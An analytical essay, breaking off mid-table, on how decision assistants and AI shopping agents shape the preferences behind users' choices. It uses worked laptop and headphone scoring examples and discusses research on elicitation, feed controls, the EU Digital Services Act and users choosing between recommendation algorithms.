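# How algorithmic decision assistants shape the preferences behind user choices

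## Preferences, choices and the assistant between them

A decision assistant is software that selects, ranks, recommends or buys options on a user's behalf. Examples include the price filter on a flight-search page, the row of suggested films on a streaming service, the robo-adviser that picks an investment portfolio based on a questionnaire, and the AI agent that places the weekly grocery order. Danaher (2019) writes that such tools affect both the options that reach their users and the choices those users can make or feel encouraged to make.

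A decision assistant needs some picture of what its user wants. If those wants are fixed, a better assistant is one with a more accurate picture. But people often work out what they want while choosing, so an assistant that asks the questions, lays out the options and puts one at the top also influences what they want. It could match its user's preferences perfectly because it had shaped them. Gal (2018), in *Algorithmic Challenges to Autonomous Choice*, asks whether one can still regard the resulting choices as expressions of what users prefer.

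### From filters to purchasing agents

Assistants differ in how much of a decision they take over. The legal scholars Gal and Elkin-Koren (2017), in *Algorithmic Consumers*, start their survey with sites such as Kayak and Expedia, which collect and organise flight prices from suppliers. TripAdvisor and Yelp add information about quality. Forecasting services such as Decide.com estimated how a product's price would soon change. Dating services such as OkCupid and Tinder go further and use a person's characteristics and past choices to narrow the options. In all these cases, Gal and Elkin-Koren say, the consumer still makes the final decision. That is true, but a service that narrows the options has already excluded some of them.

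An algorithmic consumer decides what to buy and carries out the purchase. It detects a need, searches, orders and pays. One proposed example is a system that combines data from sensors on a pet and in its food bag, works out when the food will run low and buys the kind that suits the animal. A washing machine that Samsung and IBM unveiled in 2015 could already order and pay for its own detergent and tell the owner afterwards.

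By the end of 2026, ordinary subscribers can have a general-purpose version of this. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents inside ChatGPT, in September for customers on its $100-a-month plan and opened them to those who pay $20 on 2 December. A dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives domestic examples: watching for apartments that match the user's budget and preferences, or noticing that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less and starting a refund request once the user approves. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, a dot starts with context from ChatGPT's memory and then learns how the user likes to work.

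Meta's rival agent, Muse, came out in the same month. It keeps working after the user closes the app, remembers preferences between sessions and makes unprompted suggestions (Constantin, 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). In one sample message from Meta's publicity, Muse mentions that Halloween is coming and offers to order costumes. Two weeks after the launch, Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*.

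For now, both OpenAI and Meta leave final approval of a purchase to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check for every purchase an agent makes through the company's payment system. The user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The system has also been open to $20 subscribers in the United States since 2 December, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026). Meta's Muse requires separate approval of each purchase even when the shopper has connected the store and saved a card, GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports. OpenAI expects its approval requirement to loosen. In a statement quoted in Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026), the company foresees users who "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits on spending,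 category or time.

The confirmation step dates back at least to two MIT Media Lab prototypes, built between 2000 and 2002, that Gal and Elkin-Koren mention. The shopper set preferences about price, warranty and the maker's reputation, the software negotiated with sellers, and the shopper confirmed the deal. This step protects shoppers less than it seems to, because someone who approves a laptop sees that laptop, and perhaps a runner-up, but not the forty others the agent rejected. The agent doesn't see every offer either. Steele notes that Amazon moved almost at once to block Muse from shopping on its site, so a Muse user may be approving the best offer from a market that excludes Amazon.

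### Two laptops

A small example helps separate the ways an assistant can change what somebody buys. A user is choosing between laptops A and B and cares about price and battery life. Each laptop has a score out of ten on each attribute. Higher scores are better, so a higher price score means a cheaper laptop. A scores 8 on price and 5 on battery life, while B scores 5 on price and 9 on battery life.

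An attribute's preference weight is how much it counts in the user's evaluation. This user gives price a weight of 0.6 and battery 0.4. A's total is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.8, slightly higher than B's 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6, so the user buys A.

| Case | Weights (price, battery) | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6, 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 | – | A |
| New belief: A's battery deserves a 4 | 0.6, 0.4 | 6.4 | 6.6 | – | B |
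| New menu: the assistant adds C (7 on price, 8 on battery) | 0.6, 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 7.4 | C |
| New weights | 0.5, 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.0 | – | B |

Suppose the assistant shows the user a test report, and the user learns that A's battery deserves a 4. A's overall score falls to 6.4, so B wins. The user still cares about the same things in the same proportions, but now knows more about A.

The assistant might instead find a laptop C that the user hadn't come across. C scores 7.4 and ranks first, again without any change in what the user cares about. By the user's own weights, adding C is worth 0.6 points. If the assistant leaves C off the list, the user loses those 0.6 points and has no way to notice.

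Now suppose that the facts and the options stay as they were, but the assistant opens with a few questions about working on trains, and the user starts to think battery life matters as much as price. With both weights at 0.5, B wins by 7.0 to 6.5. This is the only case in which a preference has changed. A smaller change would also have been enough. A's lead over B is 7*w* − 4, where *w* is the weight on price, so the two laptops tie at *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. A drift from 0.60 to 0.56 would switch the choice from A to B, and few people know their own weights to two decimal places.

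Whether the user who moved to equal weights was helped or harmed depends on which weights are used to judge the choice. Buying B loses 0.2 points under the old weights but gains 0.5 under the new ones. Each choice scores better under the weights that led to it, so the scores give no basis for choosing between the two sets. In the other two cases the weights stay the same, so they provide a fixed measure of whether the assistant did any good.

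The purchase doesn't show which of the three happened. A user who learns about A's battery and a user whose weights shift both buy B. Software that works from the listed scores will infer from either purchase that the buyer's weight on price is below 0.57. That is wrong for the buyer who only learned a fact, whose weight is still 0.6, so that buyer's next recommendations will give price too little weight. Real cases also mix the three. A new option can draw attention to an attribute and so change its weight, and a true statement about batteries can inform and persuade at once.

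### Where the assistant's picture comes from

An assistant can draw on what the user says, what the user picks from a menu, a prediction, or somebody's judgement of what would be good for the user. Each of these also gives the assistant a way to change the preference it is supposed to serve.

A stated preference is what a user says they want, through settings, filters, answers or instructions. A request such as "Cheap, with a decent battery" doesn't specify how much each criterion matters, so the weights have to come from somewhere else. Gal and Elkin-Koren explain that designers set the weights in simpler assistants, while systems that use machine learning revise them based on past data. Gal points out in *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice* that, in both cases, a user may set some of the parameters and have no information about the others or about how much each one counts. Someone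 who has never thought about what an extra hour of battery life is worth may well adopt whatever trade-off the tool uses.

The menu is the set of options an assistant shows, with their order and description. A user's choice from a menu is evidence of what they want, but the menu limits how much can be inferred from the choice. If the laptop user chooses A over B, their weight on price must be above 0.57. If they choose C over both, the weight could be anywhere between 0.33 and 0.75, a range that includes both people who prefer A to B and people who prefer B to A.

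The user may also have had no weights at all until the menu appeared. A constructed preference is one that a person forms while choosing, so the way the choice is presented can influence it. Hill (2008), in *The Rationality of Preference Construction (and the Irrationality of Rational Choice)*, observes that economists have traditionally assumed that preferences are fixed, and illustrates the idea of construction with an old story about three baseball umpires. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them". Applied to preferences, the third umpire's view is that they do not exist until someone chooses.

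Constructing preferences from context needn't be a failure of reason. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018) argue in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that people must construct their preferences at least some of the time, and that what matters is whether they do it reasonably. They object that the standard tests of rational choice implicitly assume that the context of a choice carries no relevant information. The options in laboratory experiments are often unfamiliar, so it may be sensible to take hints from the context. For example, someone who knows nothing about laptops can learn something about what counts as decent battery life from a page full of machines that run for twelve hours. But this defence holds only to the extent that the menu is a fair sample, and whoever designs the menu may have other aims.

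A predicted preference is a system's inference about what a user wants, based on the behaviour of that user and of similar users. The data that Gal and Elkin-Koren list include purchases, searches, email, reading habits and readings from wearable sensors such as a Fitbit. From such data an algorithm might conclude that a consumer likes to buy what her close friends buy, and adjust its parameters to match. The attraction is that she doesn't have to say anything, but this also means she has no occasion to object. The prediction then determines what she sees next, and her choices from that selection feed the next prediction. Through this feedback loop, the system can end up learning from behaviour that it partly caused.

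Paternalistic adjustment deliberately departs from what the user says or does. A designer who believes that buyers overlook how batteries age might build an assistant that gives battery life a weight of 0.5, regardless of the user's own weight. It would then recommend B to the user who prefers A. The argument for doing this is that people make mistakes, but people also differ, so a correction that suits most of them can hurt the rest. Sunstein (2024) gives the example of home energy reports, which are meant to save households money and reduce the costs that their consumption puts on others. He writes that sending the reports to people who don't want them seems to leave those people worse off, whereas sending them only to people who want them and would benefit could bring significant gains.

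A careful adjustment aims at the user's considered preference, which is what the user would choose after careful thought with all the information available at the time. If the battery really deserves a 4 and the user could have found that out, the considered choice is B, even if the user is about to choose A.

### The gap between actual and considered choices

The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, put this gap into notation. *X* stands for the features of the person and the situation that bear on a decision, and *U*(*D*|*X*) for the utility of making decision *D*. The choice that maximises utility is *D*\*(*X*), which they identify with the considered choice. What the person actually chooses is *D*(*X*). The error is the difference between them:

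ε(*X*) = *D*(*X*) − *D*\*(*X*)

The target, *D*\*, is called "reflective equilibrium", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who applied it to moral judgement. It doesn't require omniscience, so a decision remains good even if it later turns out badly or the person's tastes change with experience. It doesn't require much reflection either, provided that the person makes the choice that careful reflection would have led to.

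Subtraction makes the most sense for quantities, such as retirement saving, the paper's leading example. A worker who saves 6% of her pay but would save 10% if she thought it through has an error of −4 percentage points. A colleague also saves 6%, so his payroll record is identical, but he is about to lose his flat and would save 2% if he thought it through. His error is +4 points.

Ludwig and colleagues argue that the familiar approaches to other people's decisions amount to different assumptions about the error, ε. People who respect revealed preference, the idea that what people choose shows what they want, assume the error is zero or small enough to leave people alone, so they would leave both workers at 6%.

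A nudge is a change in the presentation of a choice that steers people without removing options or changing prices much. The classic case is to enrol employees in a savings plan unless they tick a box to stay out. Nudging assumes that everybody errs in the same direction, here by saving too little. Suppose one worker would save 10% on reflection, while another would save 2% but currently saves 6%. If the employer sets the default at 10% and both go along with it, she arrives at her considered choice, but his error doubles from 4 to 8 percentage points. A weaker version of the assumption claims only that the average error is large and in a known direction, and accepts that some people will lose. Defenders of nudges can reply that the second worker is free to opt out and will do so if it matters to him. Ludwig and colleagues doubt this because people often go along with a default mindlessly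 or in confusion, so his staying in reveals little about what is good for him.

Ordinary recommender systems offer people what similar people would have chosen. This assumes that people's errors average to zero once the system has accounted for the features of the person and the choice, so that enough data will cancel them out. A system recommending a savings rate might find that comparable workers save about 6% and recommend 6%. If all of them were saving 4 percentage points too little, more data would make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

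Leaving people alone and recommending by similarity both allow for differences between people but not for systematic error. Nudging allows for systematic error, but only in one direction. The proposed AI "thought partner", which would help each person toward their considered choice, is an attempt to allow for both differences and systematic error. It depends on whether anyone can tell where *D*\* lies.

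The evidence that errors exist is better than the evidence about their size. Ludwig and colleagues cite a representative survey in which more than half of Americans aged 60 to 79 wished they had saved more earlier in life. But people looking back at seventy know what has happened since they were forty, and the considered choice excludes hindsight by definition, so some of that regret isn't error as Ludwig and colleagues define it. They also suggest a more direct test, which is to give a small random sample of users extra information and suggestions and see who changes their mind. Users whose choice already matches their considered choice should change it less.

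This test works well for beliefs. If the laptop buyer is told that A's battery deserves a 4 and switches to B, the switch shows that the earlier choice rested on a mistake. The test is harder to interpret for weights. If the extra suggestion is to think about train journeys, and the buyer moves from 0.6 to 0.5 and switches to B, the test result is the same, but the suggestion may have created a new preference rather than exposed an error in the old one. After careful thought, the buyer might settle on 0.6 with one set of questions and 0.5 with another, in which case what the user "would choose on reflection" depends partly on who asks the questions.

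## Parameters and controls that users set

A laptop shop's search page might have a box for the maximum price and two sliders, one for how much price matters and one for battery life. Software turns these settings into a ranking in two steps. It first removes every option that breaks a hard limit, such as the maximum price. It then gives each remaining option *j* the same kind of weighted total as in the laptop example, and sorts by it:

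*S*(*j*) = *w*₁*x*₁(*j*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*j*) + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ(*j*)

Here *w* is an attribute's weight and *x* is the option's score on it, and the weights add up to 1. With a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on battery life, A scores 6.8, B 6.6 and C 7.4. *The Consumer Product Selection Process in an Internet Age*, which surveyed the shopping software of 2001, calls this method weighted adding and counts it among the more accurate ranking systems that such software makes available to shoppers.

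People without software also often cut the market down to a consideration set, the few options they seriously compare, and then choose from it. Ding, Gaskin and Hauser (2009) point to evidence that models with these two stages often predict choices more accurately than models with one. They add that the decision to consider a product may work quite differently from the decision to buy it.

A limit removes any option that falls short, while weighted adding lets the option's other strengths make up for it. Suppose the user sets a price limit that only laptops scoring 8 or more on price can meet. C scores 7, so it disappears, and A tops the list with 6.8. Under this user's weights, C's missing point on price lowers its total by only 0.6, and its three extra points on battery life add 1.2, so weighted adding alone would have ranked C first. The limit is right if the user can't spend more, but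 if "under $1,000" was a round number typed in a hurry, it has hidden the best laptop for this user.

### Where the numbers come from

Few shoppers start with feature weights that add up to 1, so an assistant may need to estimate them. The 2001 survey describes PlanSmartChoice, a program for choosing among plans, which first asked users to pick the features they considered most important. It then asked how much a high rating on each one mattered, and estimated the weights from the answers. The simplest method is to divide each importance score by the sum of the scores. A user who gives price a 9 and battery life a 6 gets weights of 9/15 and 6/15, or 0.6 and 0.4.

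Other tools skipped the ratings. Camera shoppers using software from frictionless.com could call themselves a "budget buyer", a "beginner" or an "expert" and receive a ready-made set of weights. The survey describes this approach as more promising, and it is less work for the user. But the user chooses only a label, so the designer has to guess how much more a budget buyer would pay for a sharper lens.

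The meaning of an importance rating also depends on how much the options differ. "Price matters a lot" means something different when laptops differ by $50 than when they differ by $1,500, and a shopper who has just arrived may not know the price range. Scholz, Dorner and colleagues (2016) write that consumers are typically unaware of all the levels available for an attribute, and that this makes the weights they specify less reliable.

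Many scoring tools can make this worse by rescaling each attribute so that the worst option on offer gets 0 and the best gets 1. With only A and B on offer, A gets 1 on price and 0 on battery life, while B gets the reverse, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Now the shop adds laptop D, which is very expensive (rated 1 on price). Nobody should buy D, because B has the same battery life and costs less. But the price ratings now run from 1 to 8, so B's price score rises from 0 to 4/7. B's total becomes 0.6 × 4/7 + 0.4, or about 0.74, and B overtakes A even though the user hasn't touched the sliders. The 0.6 weight on price now covers a much wider range of prices, so each dollar of difference affects the total less.

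A tool can avoid this by fixing its scales in advance or by showing the range beside the slider. A setting reveals little about a user's preference unless the user knows what a point on the scale represents.

### Attributes without a control

So far we have assumed a slider for everything the user cares about. Suppose this user also wants a laptop that is easy to repair, and would give ease of repair a weight of 0.20, price 0.48 and battery life 0.32. The shop has no control for ease of repair, and its formula leaves it out.

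| Laptop | Score from the two sliders | Ease of repair | Score with repair counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.8 | 8 | 7.04 |
| B | 6.6 | 5 | 6.28 |
| C | 7.4 | 3 | 6.52 |

The list puts C first, although A would suit this user best. The settings are accurate and the sum is correct, but any attribute missing from the formula, in this case repair, has a weight of zero. A determined user can read the product pages and account for repair by hand, but the tool was supposed to save them that work. A designer can also include an attribute that users can't control. For example, a shop might add points for its own profit margin.

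Leaving out the control for a product attribute may also change how much a shopper cares about that attribute. In a controlled experiment published in 2003, the marketing researchers Gerald Häubl and Kyle Murray had participants shop with a recommendation agent, a tool that takes in a shopper's preferences about product attributes and returns a sorted list of products. They compared attributes that the agent included with attributes that it left out, keeping everything else equal. The results strongly supported their prediction that including an attribute would make it more prominent in purchase decisions. The effect could also carry over into later choices that shoppers made without the agent.

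This second result matters more because a sorted list can't explain it. While people are using the tool, the list alone could produce the effect without changing anyone's preferences, because it puts products that do well on the included attributes at the top and busy shoppers buy from the top. Once the tool is gone, the cause has to be something the shoppers took away with them. They may have treated the choice of attributes as a hint from someone who knows the product, reasoning that a tool wouldn't ask about battery life unless battery life mattered. Or they may still have had an attribute in mind after spending some minutes stating how much they cared about it.

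If shoppers take a setting as a hint that an attribute matters, following it is reasonable, as with hints from a menu, only if the designer has no other aim, such as selling laptops that happen to have excellent batteries. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Double Agents* notes that many tools of this kind exist both to help buyers and to steer them, and gives General Motors' Auto Choice Advisor as an example. If the setting merely brings the attribute to mind, it gives shoppers no reason to care more about it or to change their considered preferences.

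Other evidence also suggests that weights learned in one choice can outlast it. In an experiment in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, people made six choices among personal computers. Some people's menus included a decoy, an option clearly worse than one of the others but not worse than all of them. In a later task, those who had picked the options that the decoys made look better were less inclined to settle for a compromise than people who had picked equivalent options from menus of two. The article attributes this to what they had learned from the decoys about how much each attribute should count, and considers better memory of the earlier picks an unlikely cause. The later task came soon after the first, however, so the learned weights may not last until someone next buys a computer.

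The order of the controls affects what users choose, even when they have a full set. In *Order in Product Customization Decisions*, Levav, Heitmann and colleagues varied the order in which buyers of custom-made suits and cars went through the attributes. The order changed the design of the suits and both the design and price of the cars, because it made buyers more or less likely to accept the firm's preselected option. It would have made no difference if each attribute simply added its own value to the total. Two of the three experiments observed real customers in the ordinary course of business, so the effect isn't confined to the laboratory.

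Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, found that tools for screening products and comparing them side by side may strongly improve the quality of decisions and reduce the effort they take. *When Electronic Recommendation Agents Backfire*, however, reports that over one to two weeks, participants who had used a recommendation agent were less satisfied with their choice and less inclined to buy. The data supported the hypothesis that the agent makes people give too much weight to practical attributes and too little to minor ones that give pleasure.

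The two findings are compatible. A designer can easily build a control for storage space, but it is harder to build one for how nice the lid feels. A shopper may therefore choose a laptop that is better on everything the tool lists and still like it less. Satisfaction after two weeks is also an incomplete measure, since the benefit of a good battery may not show until the third year.

### Instructions in ordinary language

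Users can ask an AI agent for a laptop that is "easy to repair, under $1,000, decent battery" even if no slider exists for repairability. But the agent still has to decide how much weight to give each criterion, whether $1,000 is a hard limit or a rough guide, and how many hours of battery life count as decent. Sliders at least show their settings. If the agent doesn't disclose these decisions, the user can check only the product it selects.

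Shoppers may not treat a budget they type in as a limit. *What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed*, from Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, describes a comparison between 40 shoppers and AI agents set up as their doubles, with the same task and budget. The human shoppers looked at products outside their stated budgets and opened pages for things they didn't intend to buy. Only 1.3% of the human–agent pairs chose exactly the same item, which the company attributes to agents being too obedient. That figure may overstate the difference, since shops sell many near-identical monitors and the same person might pick a different one on another day. The browsing is better evidence because it shows people treating their own limits as provisional, while a filter or a literal-minded agent would have enforced them.

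Agents can also be swayed by things their users never mentioned. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested 17 models on shopping sites that the experimenters could alter, and gave agents written preferences, such as a tight budget, to see how their choices changed. It found strong, systematic biases in response to prices, ratings, product order and nudges. In effect, a user's written preferences only adjust the weight an agent already gives to such factors.

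Users may also not have formed clear preferences when they write a request. *Beyond expert users* (2026) introduces COSHOP, a shopping benchmark that models users who construct their preferences during the conversation. Current agents systematically left those preferences underdeveloped. An agent that acts immediately on a request for "decent battery" may be following a preference that the user would have changed after one good question.

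*Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) proposes that how much a user hands over to an agent should depend on how well the user can specify the preference, how easily anyone can verify the outcome and how much is at stake. A $6 pack of batteries is easy to specify and check, and little is at stake, so the agent can buy it. As preferences become harder to specify, outcomes harder to verify or stakes higher, the agent should move from buying to drawing up a shortlist, and then to a rough first filter. A laptop falls somewhere in between because the user can easily write down the specifications they want, but not whether they will like the keyboard.

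### Controls on feeds

On a video site or social network, the user usually sets no weights. The site ranks items using predictions based on the user's past behaviour and provides buttons for correcting the ranking. In *Does This Button Work?* (2022), Becca Ricks and Jesse McCrosky of the Mozilla Foundation tested the effect of YouTube's buttons, using data from 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension. The extension added a button for rejecting a video, and clicking it sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback or, in the control group, none. Ricks and McCrosky then measured how often YouTube recommended similar videos.

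Compared with the control group, YouTube's "Don't recommend channel" button prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. "Dislike" prevented 12% and "Not interested" 11%. "Don't recommend channel" comes closest to a hard limit because it specifies a channel to exclude. "Dislike" and "Not interested" only give a hint about taste, which YouTube weighs against everything else it has recorded about the user. The volunteers had joined a project about regrettable recommendations, so they probably cared more about their recommendations than most people do, and YouTube may have changed its system since 2022.

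*Trends in the Coerciveness of Amazon Book Recommendations* measures how difficult it is for users to change their preferences, which it calls Barrier-to-Exit. This barrier grew significantly over time among the Amazon book users it analysed. By the paper's own account, the sample may not be representative and the measure may not capture a real barrier to exit, so the result is more a reason for further research than a finding about Amazon.

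A larger change would be to rank the whole feed by what people say they want. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues examined this on Twitter in a study published in 2025. They compared Twitter's engagement-based ranking, which favours posts that people are likely to click on, reply to or share, with reverse chronological order. The engagement ranking amplified emotionally charged posts and posts hostile to the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Ranking by stated preference reduced the angry, partisan and hostile material, but it risked reinforcing echo chambers, since people may well ask to hear from their own side.

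The users in that study rated individual posts, which people are unlikely to do for a daily feed. A platform that wanted to rank this way would have to predict the ratings, so it would still be inferring preferences, although from better evidence than clicks. The echo-chamber result also suggests that stated preferences may not settle how a feed should be ranked, because a user might want a calmer feed and also, on reflection, want to know what the other side thinks.

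Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, users must be able to switch between them at any time, using a control directly accessible from where the ranking appears. But Article 27 doesn't require platforms to offer more than one. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to provide at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests.

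A feed without profiling could show the newest or most popular posts first. It could also put the platform's own products first, because Article 38 restricts the data used for a ranking but not whose interests it serves. Switching profiling off removes the user's real interests from the formula along with the platform's guesses about them, so ranking by popularity may be the worst option for someone with unusual tastes.

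### Choosing the algorithm itself

A bolder proposal would let users choose a ranking from a third party. Resnick and Varian imagined in 1997 that shops and recommender systems would be separate businesses. Francis Fukuyama and co-authors revived the idea in 2020 under the name "middleware", and the social network Bluesky already lets users subscribe to different feeds. These approaches rely on users being able to tell a ranking that serves them from one that doesn't, which Schleef (2026) tested in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*.

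The products in Schleef's experiment were lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10 that differed only in their probabilities, so a single question was enough to build a personal ranking. Each participant named the smallest sure amount they would take instead of an even chance of $10 or nothing. An answer of $5 indicates risk neutrality, a lower answer indicates risk aversion, and a higher one indicates a taste for risk. Schleef used the answer to calculate how much each lottery was worth to that person.

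One algorithm, the aligned one, ranked the lotteries by their worth to the participant. The other, the platform algorithm, subtracted what each lottery would cost to provide:

platform score = (scaled value to the participant) − (expected payout ÷ 10)

For a participant who would accept $2.50 in place of the even chance, Schleef's formula gives a sure sum of *x* dollars a scaled value of √(*x*/10). A guaranteed $5 therefore has a value of 0.71, and an even chance of $10 or $5 has a value of 0.85, the same as a guaranteed $7.29. The aligned algorithm ranks the gamble first. The platform algorithm ranks the guaranteed $5 first because the gamble costs $7.50 on average, which gives it a platform score of 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10, compared with 0.71 − 0.50 = 0.21 for the guaranteed $5. The platform algorithm uses a correct estimate of this person's preference for safety to promote a safe option that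 costs less.

Schleef analysed data from 284 participants, who each made ten choices with each algorithm, in random order. Each time, they saw the top ten of 20 lotteries under the heading "Algorithm 1" or "Algorithm 2". They knew that different algorithms had selected and ordered the lists, but not how. They took the first lottery 44.6% of the time with the aligned algorithm and 21.3% with the platform algorithm, so they noticed that the top of the list had become less useful. Even so, the platform algorithm lowered the value of the chosen lottery by about $0.57, from roughly $6, for a risk-neutral participant. For a cautious participant who had named $3, Schleef's estimates imply a smaller loss of about $0.21, because the platform algorithm's list was still adjusted for that caution. Choices took about 18 seconds with either algorithm.

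Participants then received $1 and a slider that set the chance of facing each algorithm in ten final rounds. Leaving it at 50–50 was free, and moving it in either direction cost two cents per percentage point. On average, participants paid $0.14 in favour of the aligned algorithm, enough to raise its chance by seven points. The amounts varied widely, and some people paid to get the platform algorithm. Participants' earlier gains from the aligned algorithm, in money or time, explained almost none of the variation in their payments. The group with the strongest taste for risk paid the most, close to $0.40, but it was the smallest group and the estimate is noisy.

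Schleef concludes that people form a coarse judgement of the two algorithms and that offering a choice may not be enough to protect them. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs more care because moving the slider cost more than it was worth. Only one of the final rounds could pay out, so spending the whole dollar to move from 50% to 100% would have raised a participant's expected winnings by about $0.29. A risk-neutral participant who knew which algorithm was better, and what it was worth, would therefore have paid nothing and left the slider in the middle, as would one who had noticed no difference. The experiment shows that people don't put a sensible price on a better ranking. It is less informative about whether they would pick the better one if the choice were free, as it is with the feed options under Article 38.

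The aligned algorithm is also based on each person's answer to a single unfamiliar question. Of the 296 people who completed the experiment, 118 gave an answer that implied they were risk-seeking and 113 gave one that implied they were risk-averse. If some of them misunderstood the question, their algorithm was aligned with a preference they didn't have, and declining to pay for it was not a mistake.

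Schleef's task was easier than real shopping because participants could see every probability and had nothing else to compare, but it was also harder because they had only a number and a colour to tell the algorithms apart. A sentence such as "Algorithm 2 also takes into account what each lottery costs us" would be close to the disclosure that Article 27 requires. Schleef suggests testing how such information changes people's choices and whether they would make any effort to get it.

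## Questions an assistant asks and answers it stores

An assistant can ask the user questions instead of waiting for them to move a slider. In this process, called elicitation, the assistant starts with a rough estimate of the user's weights, picks a question, revises the estimate based on the answer, and then either asks another question or recommends a product. What it learns depends on which questions it picks.

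An assistant is again choosing between laptops A and B, but it knows nothing about the user, so it treats every weight on price from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It asks whether price or battery life matters more, and the user says price. That rules out weights below 0.5. The remaining weights average 0.75, so the assistant recommends A, which is the better laptop for anyone whose weight on price is above 0.57. But one in seven users who truthfully answer "price" have a weight between 0.5 and 0.57, and B would suit them better. The assistant could have shown both laptops and asked whether B's longer battery life was worth its higher price. If users can answer that question, their answers separate those better suited to A from those better suited to B.

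### More questions or more options

An assistant that is still unsure what a user wants can ask another question, or it can show several products and let the user pick. Cao and Hu (2026) analyze this trade-off in *A Solicit-Then-Suggest Model of Agentic Purchasing*. In their model, each customer's ideal product is a point in a space with *d* dimensions, which we can think of as product attributes. The assistant asks *m* rounds of questions and then shows *k* products, and the customer chooses one. Questions and options are substitutes, because an assistant that has learned more about the customer needs fewer products to cover the remaining uncertainty.

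Asking more questions and showing more products improve the match at different rates. The expected loss from an imperfect match falls roughly in proportion to 1/*m* for *m* questions and to *k*^(−2/*d*) for *k* products with *d* attributes. Doubling the number of questions therefore halves the loss, however many attributes there are. With two attributes, doubling the number of products also halves it. With ten, halving the loss takes 32 times as many products, because products spread over ten dimensions leave wide gaps between them. With one attribute, doubling the number of products cuts the loss to a quarter, so someone who cares only about screen size gains more from a longer list than from more questions. These rates don't give the starting loss, and ten attributes still take more questions to cover than two.

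If the assistant will recommend a single product, the best policy in the model is to ask about whatever it is most uncertain about, until it is equally uncertain about everything. If it will show several products, it can ask less about attributes the menu can cover. For example, it might skip the question about screen size and show both a small laptop and a large one.

Answering questions also takes effort. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models both the effort of stating preferences and the effort of examining options, and lets the user decide how precise to be. A vague request can then be a sensible choice for someone who would rather look through five laptops than describe the one they want.

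### When the user has no answer yet

In Cao and Hu's model, the ideal product exists before the conversation starts, and the questions only uncover it. But *Beyond expert users* found in a small study that real shoppers often can't say what they want. The study asked 25 people to imagine buying a sweater and answer ten questions about features such as neckline and material. They could answer, ask to see examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody answered all ten unaided. People went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. Any written answer counted as a preference, so people may have given a few of these answers just to get to the next question.

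The agents in the accompanying benchmark mostly asked questions and showed examples, and none volunteered an explanation of a technical feature. Claude Sonnet 4.6, since superseded, found the right item 94.3% of the time when it was given the simulated user's full preferences at the start. When it had to develop those preferences in a conversation of up to five turns, the user ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time.

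Explaining what happens to a fabric in the wash gives the user information, so the resulting preference is probably closer to the considered one. Examples are less neutral, since somebody has to choose which sweaters to show. Questions can also push people away from what they had in mind. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) tested Attrify, a tool that questions people about a vague quality, such as good writing, until it can turn their description into something a computer can calculate. One participant found it useful to be made to separate minor grammar mistakes from errors that affect clarity. For another, the tool's attempt to reach a computable definition interfered with the preference they had expressed. Of 32 participants, 12 would choose Attrify for a similar task and 16 would choose the simpler tool it was compared with.

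Even people who know what they want may answer differently when the wording changes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, had people compare a vehicle's short routes in a game. Each move lost a point, a coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. A route can look better because it has collected more points so far, or because its driver made better decisions. Changing only the question, not the scoring, moved people's answers toward one standard or the other in some of the settings tested. An assistant would be wrong about its user if it treated such a shift as a change in the weight the user gives to each outcome.

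### A truthful answer to the wrong question

A question can mislead even if the user understands it perfectly and the software handles the answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, gives an example with two pairs of headphones. The products have scores out of ten on three attributes. Li doesn't name the first, so call it sound quality. The second is comfort and the third is battery life. A scores 9, 4 and 6 and has a price of 103. B scores 4, 10 and 6 and has a price of 114. Each product's value to a user is

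*U* = (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *w*₃*x*₃) / 10 − (price − lowest price) / 400

The first user cares mostly about sound, with weights of 0.68 for sound, 0.22 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. A is worth 0.612 + 0.088 + 0.060 = 0.760 to this user. B is worth 0.272 + 0.220 + 0.060, less about 0.028 for its higher price, or 0.525. The second user cares mostly about comfort, with weights of 0.22 for sound, 0.68 for comfort and 0.10 for battery life. The assistant asks each user only whether comfort or battery life matters more.

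| User | Weights (sound, comfort, battery) | Value of A | Value of B | Answer | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.68, 0.22, 0.10 | 0.760 | 0.525 | Comfort | B |
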